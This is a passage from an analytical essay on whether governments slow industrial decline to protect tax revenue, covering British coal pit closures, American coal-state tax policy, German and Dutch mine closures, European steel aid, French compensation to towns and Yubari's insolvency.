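These gaps are a very rough proxy for the share of jobs that stayed lost. Benefit costs depend mostly on whether people have work, and the employment gap was above the 57% break-even share for two years. Tax depends on what people earn, and the earnings gap was above 57% for about five years. Closing the costliest pits therefore seems to have cost the government money for between two and five years. Closing Cortonwood, which had a break-even share of 25%, cost money for ten years or more.

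The true period could be longer or shorter. The survey does not cover self-employed people, so a miner who became a taxi driver counts as having no earnings, which makes the losses look bigger. But the comparison leaves out people who didn't get a job because a former miner took it. They cost the Treasury money too, and Glyn was probably right that there were many of them in the 1980s.

The effect on whole communities lasted longer. Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill of Sheffield Hallam University, who have studied the coalfields since the 1990s, began by asking why unemployment benefit claims there were no higher than before, even though most of the pits had shut by the early 1990s. *The impact on welfare and public finances of job loss* (Beatty and Fothergill, 2017) explains that some of the men had moved away or commuted to other towns, but the largest group had left the labour market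 altogether. Most of that group were claiming incapacity benefits, which support people who are too ill or disabled to work.

Beatty and Fothergill call this hidden unemployment, but they don't accuse the claimants of fraud. Mining and heavy industry left many people with bad backs, damaged lungs and other health problems, and many of them kept working while jobs were plentiful. Once the jobs had gone, employers could choose younger and fitter applicants, and people with health problems qualified for incapacity benefits. The best evidence for this explanation is the timing, because claims surged after the mines closed, even though far more people did work that harmed their health when the mines were open. The geography also fits, since 18 of the 20 districts with the highest claim rates in 2016 were old industrial areas.

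The number of people out of work on incapacity benefits in Britain rose from about 750,000 at the end of the 1970s to about 2.5 million. After adjusting for differences in health between places, Beatty and Fothergill estimated that 900,000 of them were hidden unemployed in 2012. Official figures greatly understated unemployment in the coalfields. Times Higher Education reported their early estimate that the real unemployment rate among men there could be 30%, compared with an official rate of 10 to 15%.

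The cost had moved to a different benefit, so a minister who looked only at the official count would have concluded that the unemployment had been temporary, as the government had forecast.

Between 1981 and 2004 the coalfields lost 222,000 male jobs in coal and gained 132,400 in other industries, according to Sheffield Hallam research that Channel 4 News reported, so about 40% of the lost jobs were not replaced. Some of the new jobs would have arrived anyway, so closure probably caused a larger shortfall. But about one in eleven working-age men left the coalfields in the 1980s, and those who found work elsewhere paid tax there. Beatty, Fothergill and Powell (2007), in *Twenty years on*, described the recovery in men's employment as strong but incomplete.

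The shortfall continued after former miners reached pension age, because younger men in the same places replaced them on incapacity benefits. Nearly 600,000 people in the former coalfields, one in six of those aged 16 to 64, now claim out-of-work benefits, according to *State of the Coalfields 2024* (2024).

### Does lost industry still cost £20 billion a year?

Beatty and Fothergill's 2017 article also estimated what the loss of industrial jobs was still costing the government. The estimate covers all industrial jobs, so coal is only a small part of it. They took the national bill for three problems and judged how much of each came from the collapse of industry:

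| Cost | National total, £ billion a year | Share due to lost industry, £ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits for people out of work through illness or disability | 33.9 | 10–14 |
| Benefits for unemployed people | over 6 | 1–1.5 |
| Low pay: benefits for people in work, and lost tax | about 30 | about 10 |

They concluded that the total "almost certainly exceeds £20 billion a year". That is too confident, because they call almost half of it "admittedly speculative". For low pay, they assumed that five million workers each paid £1,000 less tax than they would have in better jobs, added the cost of tax credits and housing benefit for people in work, and attributed a third of the result to lost industry. Low pay is also common in seaside towns, rural areas and parts of London, which had little heavy industry to lose.

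Without the low-pay part, the total is between £11 billion and £15.5 billion, or up to 2% of British public spending at the time. This smaller total is more reliable, though it also depends on judgement. The researchers looked at where claimants lived and estimated how many fewer there would be if old industrial areas had ordinary job markets. For unemployment benefits, they assumed that lost industry explained about half of the unemployment in those areas.

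The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in *There's economics and then there's not economics really* that even a correct figure would measure the wrong thing, because the researchers counted the costs of industrial decline and left out the gains. Taxpayers no longer pay a coal subsidy that had reached £1.3 billion a year, or about £5 billion in today's money by the institute's conversion. Steel and electricity companies no longer have to buy expensive British coal.

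The objection is correct in principle, but nobody can simply take £5 billion from £20 billion, because the subsidy went to one industry and the £20 billion covers all of them. Coal needs its own comparison. Beatty and Fothergill report that in 2008 the English and Welsh coalfields still had 150,000 more working-age men outside the labour market than at the start of the 1980s. Suppose that each of them cost as much as the average incapacity claimant, about £14,000 a year including housing and disability benefits, and would otherwise have paid £7,000 in tax:

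150,000 × (£14,000 + £7,000) ≈ £3.2 billion a year

That is less than the £5 billion, so ending the subsidy may eventually have saved money. But the £5 billion figure is based on the industry needing as much help forever. Productivity doubled after the strike, partly because of new investment, and Glyn says that by 1991–92 the government was paying no subsidy towards British Coal's losses. Closing the worst pits in the 1980s probably paid for itself eventually, but closing pits that were close to breaking even in 1992 probably did not.

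Unions were still making Glyn's argument shortly before the last deep mines closed. In 2014 they said shutting Kellingley and Thoresby, which employed 1,300 miners, would cost £75 million in lost income tax and national insurance over three years, according to World Coal's *Closing UK coal mines will cost more than keeping them open*. Both mines closed in 2015.

### What the government wanted

The government cared about public money but concentrated on the Coal Board's losses, a single large figure that ministers had to defend every year. The costs of closure would be spread over redundancy schemes, several benefits and lost revenue from three or four taxes, and would partly fall on later governments.

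Ministers also had other aims, which are unusually well documented in official papers released since 2010. The historian Richard Vinen used these papers in *A War of Position?* (2019) to reconstruct how Margaret Thatcher's government prepared for the 1984 strike. Many of those involved remembered the miners' strikes of 1972 and 1974, the second of which had helped bring down the Conservative prime minister Edward Heath. In April 1981 Nigel Lawson, then a Treasury minister, wrote that he wanted an unsubsidised coal industry open to private companies. He thought there would be no progress until the government dealt with "the problem of monopoly union power". Ministers also worried that high pay for miners would encourage other workers to ask for more.

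Two months earlier, the government had backed down within a week when a list of threatened pits leaked and miners walked out. It then spent heavily to prepare for the next confrontation. Lawson became energy secretary and built up huge stocks of coal at power stations. He limited imports to avoid provoking the miners, and asked for compensation for the electricity company, which would otherwise have bought cheaper foreign coal. The Treasury opposed this. Vinen observes that preparing for the strike meant temporarily setting aside the Treasury's normal priorities.

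The strike cost far more than the pits. A Treasury minister told MPs that it would add about £1.5 billion to government borrowing if the strike ended at Christmas, according to Hansard's *Coal industry dispute*. That is more than five years of losses at the costliest pits, and the strike lasted until March. Stockbrokers put the wider cost at £240 million a month, including the income tax that striking miners were not paying, and the Liberal leader David Steel pressed Lawson on it in the Commons, Hansard records. Lawson, by then chancellor, had called the spending a worthwhile investment. He may have believed it would pay off financially, but no government would have fought the strike to improve its budget in the next few years.

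Thatcher's terms for a settlement also suggest that she cared more about control than money. According to papers described in Jones's *No gloating over Arthur Scargill's defeat*, she would not settle unless the union conceded in writing that the Coal Board decided which uneconomic pits to close.

The government may also have refused to publish a costing because any estimate would have required the number of closures, and ministers were keeping the plans secret. In public they spoke of about 20,000 job losses in the coming year. In private, the Coal Board's chairman, Ian MacGregor, had talked in September 1983 of closing 75 pits and cutting 55,000 jobs. By January he wanted to cut 44,000 jobs over two years, according to a note that exists in a single typed copy and is quoted in Jones's *Thatcher cover up MacGregor's secret hit list for pit closures*.

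The memos that Vinen quotes cover losses, pay, coal stocks and the union, but not the taxes that redundant miners would stop paying. This is fairly good evidence that lost tax hardly figured in the decision, but it is not conclusive, because ministers avoided putting things on paper in the months before the strike and officials left some conversations unrecorded.

By 1992 the union was no longer a serious threat, and the main argument was about markets. The government had privatised the electricity industry, and the new companies were switching from coal to gas. Heseltine argued that intervening would make electricity expensive for British industry. A committee of MPs found that the new gas power stations would not be cheaper than most of the coal stations they were replacing. The public was furious, including many Conservative voters. In March 1993, under pressure from its voters and its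 own MPs, the government reprieved 12 of the pits, though most of those closed soon afterwards. West Germany kept paying its mines to stay open.

### North Sea oil

Tax revenue from North Sea oil made the pit closures of the 1980s easier to afford. Production had begun in 1975, and the government taxed it heavily. The revenue grew from about £0.5 billion in 1978–79 to a peak of about £12 billion in 1984–85, the year of the miners' strike. That was about 8% of government revenue and 25 times the £480 million that Glyn estimated the closures would cost. During the strike, power stations also burned oil in place of coal, at great expense.

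The oil money had nearly vanished by the second round of closures, which weakens the apparent fit with the pessimists' theory that governments neglect workers once they have another source of income. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and by 1991–92 the revenue was only about £1 billion. The country was in recession, and the government was about to borrow some £36 billion in a single year. A government trying to protect its tax base would have had much more reason to keep the pits open in 1992 than in 1984, but this one announced 31 closures in one day and refused to find out what they would cost.

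## How did American coal states respond when coal revenue fell?

Coal states mostly tried to sustain the coal industry, often by taxing it less, but it kept declining. Of the past cases, this one comes closest to the forecast's conditions, because some American governments get a large part of their revenue directly from the declining industry. A coal county notices its lost revenue within a year or two, whereas the federal government could easily overlook the taxes that displaced factory workers stopped paying.

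Between 2015 and 2019, fossil fuels supplied 59% of the revenue that state and local governments raised themselves in Wyoming and 9.4% in West Virginia, according to Resources for the Future's *More than Just Jobs*. Those figures include oil and gas, so coal's share is smaller. American coal output fell by about a third between 2007 and 2017, mainly because natural gas became a cheaper fuel for power stations.

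### How coal money reaches a budget

Governments charge coal companies in several ways. A severance tax applies to coal when it is mined, usually as a percentage of its value. Counties and school districts tax the mine and its equipment as property, and in Wyoming they also tax the value of the coal mined each year. A company that mines public land pays a royalty, which is a share of the coal's value, and a one-off bonus for winning the lease. The federal government passes about half of its royalties to the state where the mine is.

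The Wyoming Mining Association, the industry's trade body, published these figures for 2013:

| Main sources of coal revenue in Wyoming, 2013 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Severance tax | 288.5 |
| Federal royalties | 259.3 |
| Property tax on the coal mined that year | 251.6 |
| Property tax on mines and equipment | 30.3 |

The severance tax was then 7%, which implies the coal was worth about $4.1 billion. Revenue from the four sources together equaled about a fifth of that.

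States divide coal revenue in complicated ways. West Virginia's severance tax was 5%, with 4.65 percentage points going to the state and the rest to counties and towns. Wyoming sends much of its coal money through trust funds to schools, roads and local governments. Morris, Kaufman and Doshi (2020) write in *Revenue at Risk in Coal-Reliant Counties* that Wyoming's system makes it very hard to see how much local governments depend on coal.

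### Counties that depend on coal

At least 26 American counties had 8% or more of their workforce in coal mining, according to an earlier brief by the same three researchers, *Why Local Governments Should Prepare for the Fiscal Effects* (2019). They looked closely at three:

- Boone County, West Virginia, had 31 mines in 2012 and 11 in 2017, and its output fell by 70%. The county government's property tax revenue fell by half and its total revenue by 38%. Boone closed three of its ten elementary schools and cut its waste collection. When a coal company went bankrupt, the state had to pass an emergency bill to cover a $9 million gap in school funding.
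- Campbell County, Wyoming, has the largest coal mine in the world. Coal made up about 59% of its taxable property value in 2016–17. Its total taxable value fell from $6.2 billion to $4.2 billion in two years.
- Mercer County, North Dakota, got about half of its general revenue from coal taxes and mineral royalties in 2016.

To generalize from these cases, Morris and colleagues compared revenue and coal output in 27 counties between 2012 and 2017, using this model:

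revenue = c + β × (last year's coal output) + state effect + year effect

The state effect allows for differences between states' tax systems, and the year effect allows for national trends. They estimated β at 0.812, which means that each ton of lost output went with a loss of about 81 cents for the county, its schools and its other local bodies. The average county lost 3.5 million tons over the period, which comes to $2.8 million, or 3% of its revenue. But if the average county lost all of its 22.9 million tons, it would lose:

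22.9 million × $0.81 ≈ $18.6 million, or about 20% of its revenue

This estimate leaves out indirect losses, such as lower sales tax revenue and house prices after miners leave, so the loss from a total collapse would probably be larger. The estimate is also shaky because one county, almost certainly Campbell, produced as much as 389 million tons in a year and dominates the average. And since the model controls for the state but not the county, the estimate partly reflects the bigger budgets of counties with bigger mines.

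Boone County's budget suggests that the estimate is too low for Appalachia. The county-government version of the model implies that Boone's lost output should have cost its government about $4 million. The county's budget was about $12.5 million midway through the decline. If that was after a 38% fall, it had lost nearly $8 million. Appalachian coal sells for several times the price of Wyoming's, so each lost ton reduces tax revenue by more.

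### What the counties told their lenders

Local governments must tell investors about serious risks when they issue bonds. Morris and colleagues read the documents for seven Campbell and Mercer county bonds that fall due between 2022 and 2039. Only two warned that carbon dioxide rules could significantly affect the facilities the bonds paid for. None explained that a collapse of coal would damage the county's economy and budget.

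Mercer County borrowed to expand its courthouse and jail. The county listed lawsuits, theft, employee injuries and natural disasters as risks, but not coal, which supplied nearly half of its general revenue. Bond documents for Campbell County's hospital described the local coal industry as a strength.

Some of these omissions are understandable, since the hospital document dates from 2009, when Campbell's mines were close to their peak. But in the county's annual report for 2017–18, officials told residents to plan for "a future with significantly less coal production" and credited earlier boards with building up savings. The county also offered staff early retirement to cut its wage bill. It couldn't do much about the decline itself, since the state sets the severance tax and utilities decide which fuel to burn.

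### West Virginia's tax cut

Severance taxes on all minerals raised $483 million in West Virginia in 2011, or 12% of the state's general revenue. By 2016 they raised $262 million, or 6%. In 2019 the state cut the tax on steam coal, which power stations burn, from 5% to 3%, in stages ending in July 2021. The West Virginia Legislature's official summary, *HB 3142* (2019), put the cost at about $64 million a year and expressed the hope that growth in mining would make up for it.

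The Charleston Gazette-Mail reported that economists told state senators the tax cut would barely slow the fall in demand, but Senator Eric Tarr argued that making business easier would bring in more revenue. At the signing ceremony, a supporter said the cut came to about 40 cents a ton. Senator Randy Smith, who works in mine safety, complained that the governor was giving up this money while looking for funds to repair the roads, according to WV MetroNews (2019).

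Even the forecast that supporters relied on, by the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers, suggests that the cut would lose money. It predicted 1,864 more jobs and $299 million more output a year. To recover the $64 million annual cost of the cut, the state would have had to collect 21% of that extra output in tax, when it normally collects about 7% of the state's economy. The cut does not protect the tax base, though its cost of about $34,000 per job per year might be reasonable in a poor region.

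A second law the same year gave mining companies a credit worth 35% of new investment, which could cancel up to 80% of their severance tax.

### Wyoming's campaign for coal

Wyoming's legislators went further, and passed a law in favour of coal in almost every session for several years:

- In 2019 they required a utility that wanted to close a coal plant to look for a buyer first. If it found one, it had to buy back the plant's electricity even if cheaper power was available, as the Associated Press (2019) reported. PacifiCorp, the main utility, said the law would have little bearing on its plans, according to the Torrington Telegram's *Can Wyoming law delay coal plant closures*.
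- In 2020 they told regulators to make utilities produce some of their electricity at coal plants that capture their carbon dioxide. The Wyoming Legislature's *HB0200* (2020) let utilities add up to 2% to customers' bills to pay for this. By 2025 a group of legislators was sponsoring a bill to repeal the mandate.
- In 2021 they set aside $1.2 million to sue states that blocked exports of Wyoming coal or caused its coal plants to close, as Gruver (2021) reported in *Wyoming backs coal with $1.2M threat to sue other Western states*. Two years later, the state had not spent any of it, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Senate OKs $1.2 Million For Pro-Coal Litigation* (2023).
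- In 2022 they cut the severance tax on surface coal from 7% to 6.5%, and in 2025 they cut it again to 6%.

Legislators had revenue in mind. The 2021 law opens with findings that coal brings the state millions of dollars a year in taxes and other revenue, according to Vote Smart's *Appropriates $1.2 Million to the Governor and Attorney General*. In a 2023 debate about carbon capture, Senator Charles Scott justified his bill by citing private profit, jobs and "additional revenue to state and local governments". Wyoming Public Media's *Lawmakers eye further carbon capture requirements* (2023) quotes his prediction of a billion dollars in tax revenue over 20 years. Revenue was one motive among several, but it was much clearer here than in the debates over Chinese imports.

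Except for the severance tax cuts, most of these laws cost the state budget almost nothing, because electricity customers would have paid. The first tax cut cost $13.3 million in fiscal year 2023 and $10.5 million in 2024, according to the WyoFile article *Wyoming slashes taxes for coal, sets up a CO2 fund*. Forecasters expected the second to cost about $10 million in its first year.

### Why cut the tax that pays the bills?

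It can make sense for a government that depends on an industry to tax it less. Suppose a state collects a total share T of the value of its coal, from all taxes and royalties, and cuts that share by c. It breaks even if:

output after the cut ÷ output without the cut = T ÷ (T − c)

Wyoming's cut in its severance tax from 7% to 6.5% would have needed 7.7% more coal output to pay for itself through that tax alone. But each extra ton also brought in royalties and property tax, and the state and its counties took about a fifth of the coal's value in total. Counting all of this revenue, the cut would have needed only 2.6% more output. Cutting one tax is therefore easier to justify when a government also taxes the industry in other ways.

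The 2022 tax cut was too small to raise sales by the required 2.6%. It saved companies about five cents a ton, less than 0.5% of the price of Wyoming coal, which sells for more than ten dollars a ton before the railway's charge. Such a small price cut does not change utilities' purchases that much, because they design plants for a particular type of coal and often buy it on long contracts. Wyoming's legislators had good reason to know this. WyoFile has reported that a 2000 study led by the University of Wyoming economist Shelby Gerking found that changes in severance tax have a negligible influence on production.

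So the cuts probably had other causes. One is that Wyoming has no income tax, so a new hospital or software company adds jobs but little revenue. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that favours moving away from fossil fuels, argues that this makes it harder for the state to move away from coal. Gratitude also played a part. Senator Jeff Wasserburger, from the coal town of Gillette, described the 2022 cut as a thank-you to the industry, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Senate gives final approval to coal severance tax reduction* (2022).

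### Did the cuts slow the decline?

There is little sign that tax cuts protected coal production or jobs. Wyoming's coal output fell by 20% between 2021 and early 2025, and the industry lost 632 jobs. Supporters of the state's tax cut say the losses might have been worse without it, and these totals alone cannot rule that out. West Virginia mined about 95 million tons in 2018 and about 85 million in 2023. Its severance revenue rose sharply in 2022 because energy prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine.

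Virginia gave tax credits to companies that mined its coal and to power stations that burned it. It is a better test because its legislative auditor, JLARC, tried to estimate what would have happened without the credits. JLARC's *Infrastructure and Regional Incentives* (2020) found that they cost the state $315 million between fiscal years 2010 and 2018, and that the extra activity returned three or four cents in revenue for each dollar of credits. After allowing for the taxes the state had to raise elsewhere, JLARC estimated that the credits left Virginia with 35 fewer jobs. The Commonwealth Institute's *Coal Tax Credits Aren’t Working* (2016) noted that Virginia's coal output and coal employment had both fallen by 67% since the credits began in 1988.

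Virginia's legislators voted in 2021 to end the state's coal tax credits. In 2019, New Mexico let its main utility borrow cheaply to cover the cost of closing the San Juan power station, instead of trying to keep it open. Coal revenue was a tiny part of both states' budgets, so their legislators could more easily accept that the industry was finished. Wyoming and West Virginia had the most revenue at stake, and they spent money on measures that evidence already suggested would fail.

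Coal has recovered a little since then. American power stations are burning more of it to meet demand from data centres, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Coal use increased as data center electricity demand reshaped U.S. power grid* (2026). This makes Wyoming's 2025 tax cut harder to judge, since output could rise for unrelated reasons. Inside Wyoming, coal's share of electricity production has kept falling, from 94% in 2008 to 47% in 2026 (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Coal’s share of electricity-production in Wyoming at all time low*).

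### Savings did more than the tax cuts

The policy that best protected Wyoming's budget dates from the coal boom. In 1974 the state created a permanent fund and paid part of its severance tax into it, then raised the tax several times as mining grew. By 2025, investment income made up 40% of the state's general fund revenue, Senator Mike Gierau told WyoFile for *Forecasters*. Oil prices and sales taxes also helped, putting state revenue ahead of the January forecast in November 2026, according to Beck (2026) in *Wyoming’s revenue picture exceeds expectations*.

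Legislators in some coal states prepared for the loss of coal revenue decades in advance by setting up funds, unlike most of the governments that later cut their tariffs. They knew the coal would eventually run out, though they did not expect customers to leave first. West Virginia did not create a similar fund until 2014, when coal revenue was already falling, and put no money into it for years.

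Wyoming has been reluctant to tax anything new. It has a small tax on wind power, and in 2019 its House of Representatives passed a tax on the profits of large retailers, but the Senate let the bill die. In its 2025 session, the legislature cut both the coal tax and homeowners' property tax, the latter by 25%, so it probably did not fear for the state's solvency.

### Federal help

Until 2025, most federal money went to miners and their communities. The largest programs were:

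- Pensions. A 2019 law lets the Treasury pay up to $750 million a year into the miners' union pension plan, which was close to insolvency.
- Cleaning up old mines. The 2021 infrastructure law provides $11.3 billion over 15 years, which also creates some local work.
- Grants for new industries. The Appalachian Regional Commission has spent nearly $500 million since 2015, and Congress gave another agency $300 million for coal communities in 2021.
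- Tax credits. A 2022 law gave clean energy projects a larger credit if they located in places that had lost coal mines or plants. A 2025 law ends the credits early for most new wind and solar projects.

Hitchcock and Raimi interviewed officials in Wyoming for Resources for the Future and found this help useful but limited, partly because local governments lacked the capacity to use it. Very little of the help replaced lost tax revenue.

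The Trump administration has shifted the emphasis to keeping mines and power stations open. In September 2025 it offered $625 million to upgrade and restart coal plants, and it has used emergency powers to stop several plants from closing. One of them, the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, lost $80 million in its first four months under an emergency order, and electricity customers have to cover the loss. Officials have justified these measures by citing the need for reliable power, not tax revenue.

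The administration's largest concession to coal companies, a cut in the federal coal royalty from 12.5% to 7%, reduced public revenue. The July 2025 tax law applied the lower rate to existing leases as well as new ones. Wyoming's forecasters expect the state to lose about $50 million a year, more than twice the cost of its own two tax cuts, and the federal government loses a similar amount. They do not expect extra mining to make up the loss. An earlier simulation by Headwaters Economics, a Montana research group, found that changing the royalty would have had a large effect on revenue and little effect on output.

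Some Republican state legislators then asked Wyoming's members of Congress to get the state a larger share of the remaining royalties, according to WyoFile's *Republican lawmakers urge Wyoming’s federal delegation to give state larger share*. One of them, John Bear, said he still supported the lower rate, although it put the state "in a bigger bind on school finance".

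## Where did governments slow industrial decline, and was revenue the reason?

West Germany kept unprofitable coal mines open for decades, European governments did the same with steelworks, and Britain took over a failing steelworks in 2025. Concern about lost tax revenue does not seem to have driven any of these decisions. Governments mostly spent more on saving the jobs than the jobs brought in as tax, and they gave other reasons, such as energy supply, social peace and national security. France did try to protect tax revenue, but it was the revenue of its towns rather than the national government, and the factories closed anyway.

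### German hard coal

In the late 1950s West Germany's hard coal mines employed 600,000 people. Then they lost customers to cheap oil and imported coal. The government taxed heating oil, paid power stations to burn German coal, and in 1968 pushed Ruhr mine owners to merge their pits into one company, later called RAG. From 1975 electricity customers also paid a surcharge, nicknamed the "coal penny", that covered the extra cost of German coal.

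Employment still fell to about 33,000 by 2007, but slowly enough for most miners to leave through early retirement, retraining or a transfer to another pit. Mining Weekly's *Germany's miners get shafted as coal power survives on imports* puts the cost of supporting the industry at about €40 billion since 1998, and the total since the late 1950s is well over €100 billion. By the end, German coal cost €250 a tonne to mine, against a market price of €80, according to Enerdata's *Germany closed its last black coal mine*.

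The industry received about €2.5 billion in 2007:

€2.5 billion ÷ 33,000 ≈ €75,000 per job per year

Suppose a miner earned €40,000 a year. The state and the social insurance funds would have collected about €24,000 of taxes and contributions on that wage, including the employer's share. If the miner lost the job, they would have lost that revenue and might have paid €13,000 a year in benefits. The total loss of about €37,000 a year was half of what public funds were spending to keep each miner employed.

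The subsidy could still have paid for itself if each mining job supported another job elsewhere, and if none of these workers would have found other work. The industry claimed to support at least that many jobs, but German unemployment was falling in 2007, so the second condition is hard to believe. The comparison also makes closure look slightly better than it was, because some costs of mining never end. Wehrmann (2018) reported in *Foundation says it can cover hard coal's "eternity costs" after phase-out* that water management and soil stabilisation in the old coalfields cost at least €220 million a year. A foundation that took over RAG's other businesses pays these costs.

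Ministers had other reasons for the subsidy. In the 1960s they feared unrest, as miners marched through the Ruhr under black flags. After the oil shock of 1973 they could also argue that coal was one of the few fuels the country had in large quantities. Politics also favoured the subsidy, because the miners' union had strong representation on the companies' boards and the Ruhr lies in North Rhine-Westphalia, the state with the most voters.

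Concern about the federal budget pushed the government to cut aid to Germany's coal mines. For twenty years electricity customers paid for much of the aid through a surcharge, which the Constitutional Court struck down in 1994. From 1996 the money had to come from the federal budget, and the government soon proposed deep cuts. Thousands of miners besieged the government quarter in Bonn in March 1997. Helmut Kohl's government then settled for cutting the aid by nearly half by 2005, without forced redundancies.

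In February 2007 Germany's federal government, the two coal states, the mining company RAG and the union agreed to end subsidised mining by 2018 in a "socially acceptable" way, giving the remaining miners eleven years' notice. The last mine, in Bottrop, closed in December 2018. ODI, a British development think tank, estimated the aid to North Rhine-Westphalia at €1.86 billion a year and found that most of it helped to sell coal rather than prepare for the end of mining.

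North Rhine-Westphalia's government had wanted to end the mining subsidy sooner. It had more miners' wages to tax than any other state, but it also paid part of the subsidy, and it evidently thought its share cost more than those taxes brought in.

### €40 billion for the lignite regions

Germany still mines lignite, a soft coal that it burns in power stations, but plans to stop by 2038 to reduce its carbon emissions. A 2020 law grants the lignite regions up to €40 billion over that period. The federal states decide how to spend up to €14 billion of it. The federal government can spend the rest on railways, roads and research institutes, and it promised to place up to 5,000 federal jobs in the regions.

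Only about 20,000 people worked directly in lignite, so the law offers €2 million per job, or about €110,000 a year for 18 years. That is three times the loss to public funds from an unemployed miner in the earlier example. The money could still do some good, since it supports whole regions, not just miners, but protecting tax revenue would not justify spending that much.

The timing suggests that votes mattered more than revenue. The cabinet approved the draft on 28 August 2019, four days before elections in Saxony and Brandenburg, both lignite states. The far-right AfD opposed the coal exit and was close to coming first in both states.

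### Limburg

The Netherlands closed all of its coal mines, in the southern province of Limburg, within ten years. *De liquidatie van de kolenmijnbouw in Limburg* explains that the state had to take part in the decision because it owned the largest of them. The mines still had coal, but cheaper fuels, including gas from the huge field discovered at Groningen in 1959, determined when they closed.

The mines had been losing about 1,500 men a year. From 1965 the rate rose to 6,000 a year, according to *Vijf jaar mijnsluiting en de gevolgen voor het personeel de periode 1965-1970*. The cuts affected one in four workers in southern Limburg and one in two in the eastern part, where the mines were. Cobbenhagen and Severijns count more than 44,000 miners and another 30,000 people in related industries who lost their jobs between 1965 and 1975.

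If revenue influenced the Dutch government at all, it probably made closure easier. Suppose all 74,000 workers would have earned 25,000 guilders in the mid-1970s and paid 40% of it in tax and contributions:

74,000 × 25,000 × 40% = 740 million guilders a year

By then the state was earning several billion guilders a year from natural gas, so it had a financial interest in the fuel that was replacing coal in Dutch homes and power stations.

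The government did try to replace the jobs. Joop den Uyl, the economics minister, promised work for every miner. The carmaker DAF opened a factory in the province with state support. The government moved the civil servants' pension fund and part of the national statistics office to Heerlen, in the middle of the coalfield, and Maastricht got a new university.

Moving a government office is a cheap way to help a region, because the state has to pay the staff wherever they work. The staff were already paying tax elsewhere, so the move doesn't enlarge the national tax base, and a government that cared only about revenue would have had no reason to make it.

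The results were mixed. Nijsten, in *Evaluatie van het regionaal-economisch beleid in het herstructureringsgebied Zuid-Limburg na de mijnsluiting*, points out that by the end of 1978 the official goal had shrunk to keeping unemployment from rising further before 1981. Many older miners never worked again and lived on disability benefits or early pensions, as in the British coalfields. Cobbenhagen and Severijns, who look at a longer period, describe a strong revival from the late 1970s and credit the large public programmes with starting it.

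### European steel in the 1980s

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, tripled its steel output between 1950 and 1970, according to *The Steel Crisis in the U.S. and EC*. Demand slumped after 1974, leaving the Community with far too many mills. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, responded with a system of production limits, described in CVCE's *Crise de la sidérurgie et diversification économique* (2014). In 1980 the Community declared a "manifest crisis", which under its coal and steel treaty allowed it to make the limits compulsory.

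Each company could sell only a set tonnage of each type of steel and paid a fine if it sold more. This kept prices up, so carmakers and builders paid for the rescue. The system also included price rules, checks on steel moving between member states, and a code limiting state aid, according to *Report No. 04* (1988) from the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament.

The code was necessary because governments were trying to outspend each other. *The Applicability of the ECSC-Cartel Prohibition (Article 65) During a “Manifest Crisis”* found that most member states were subsidising their steelmakers to avoid cutting capacity. Each had a motive, because if France let a mill close, a German or Italian mill would get the orders and another country's treasury would get the tax. From 1981 the code allowed aid only in return for capacity cuts, and governments had to pay out the last of it by the end of 1985.

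Governments spent roughly 38 billion ECU (the unit that preceded the euro) on the steel industry between 1980 and 1985, while employment in it fell from about 600,000 to about 400,000. With an average of 500,000 workers over the six years, that comes to about 13,000 ECU per worker per year. An unemployed steelworker probably cost a government about as much in benefits and lost tax.

Protecting jobs therefore came closest to paying for itself in steel. The aid would have paid for itself only if the whole industry would otherwise have disappeared for good, which nobody expected. Much of the money also went toward old debts or the costs of closing plants.

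The governments' declared aim was to shrink the steel industry in an orderly way. The European Commission (1985) wanted new rules to stop subsidies from undoing the restructuring and to bring supply and demand back "into balance". According to Hansard, Leon Brittan, the British trade secretary, welcomed a "tough new code on state aids" because it would protect British firms from subsidised competitors. The production limits ended in 1988. Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán note that the Commission tried similar measures in other industries and failed, so steel was an exception even at the time.

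### France pays the town when the factory closes

France has a scheme that helps towns replace revenue they lose when a business closes. The state uses its own revenue to pay local governments whose business tax base, or income from mining royalties, drops sharply from one year to the next. Banque des Territoires, a public body that lends to local governments, traces the current version to the 2010 budget law, which Parliament passed when it abolished the old business tax.

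A town qualifies only if the loss is large compared with its total tax revenue. It normally receives up to 90% of the loss in the first year, three quarters of that payment in the second, and half of it in the third. A town that used to collect €2 million a year from a factory would get:

€1.8 million + €1.35 million + €0.9 million = €4.05 million

The payments cover about two thirds of a town's losses over three years and then stop, so the town has that long to find another employer, raise other taxes or cut services. Towns in areas with very heavy job losses can receive payments for longer.

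Since 2024 the French state has also compensated towns for large losses of property tax when industrial sites close, according to *Taxe foncière* (2025) by Les EPL, a federation of companies owned by local governments. Members of Parliament had openly asked for this on revenue grounds. One amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, proposed a €10 million fund because closures were causing "significant losses of tax revenue". It cited La Couronne, a town in western France that stood to lose 8 to 12% of its property tax revenue.

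American towns lacked this kind of insurance during the China shock, when transfers from other governments did not rise to cover their losses. It costs the French state far less than subsidizing the factories would. But it does nothing for the workers, and it may make closures easier, since a mayor who expects three years of payments has less reason to fight a closure.

The insurance also has gaps. The 2010 reform created a second fund, which takes money from towns that gained from the new taxes and gives it to those that lost. Fessenheim, in Alsace, still had to pay into this fund after the state closed its nuclear power station in 2020. Parliament fixed this only for places whose business tax had fallen by at least 70%, and one member complained to the government that this left out many others, according to an Assemblée nationale document. Towns also depend on the national budget for a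 separate payment that makes up for the state's tax breaks on industrial sites. The state has proposed cutting this payment, and estimated that the cut would take about 0.57% of the affected towns' operating revenue, according to another Assemblée nationale document.

### Yubari

Yubari, a coal town on Japan's northern island of Hokkaido, had about 117,000 residents in 1960. Japan subsidised its coal mines for decades, partly with a tariff on imported oil, but in 1987 the government decided to halve output. Yubari's last pit closed in 1990. By 2007 the town had 13,000 residents, 40% of them aged 65 or over.

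The subsidies had gone mainly to the mines, and the town had to deal with what the companies left behind, including housing that it took over. It also borrowed heavily to turn itself into a resort, a plan Fluechter (2016) sums up as a move from *tankō* (mining) to *kankō* (tourism). The town built hotels, a ski slope and a coal-mining theme park, but too few tourists came. Officials hid the growing deficit for years by moving short-term loans between the town's accounts.

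National aid had made this possible, and that aid ended when the national government ran short of money. The law that gave extra money to mining areas expired in 2001, and Tokyo then cut its general subsidies to towns to control its debt, the NZ Herald reported. Yubari announced in June 2006 that it was insolvent.

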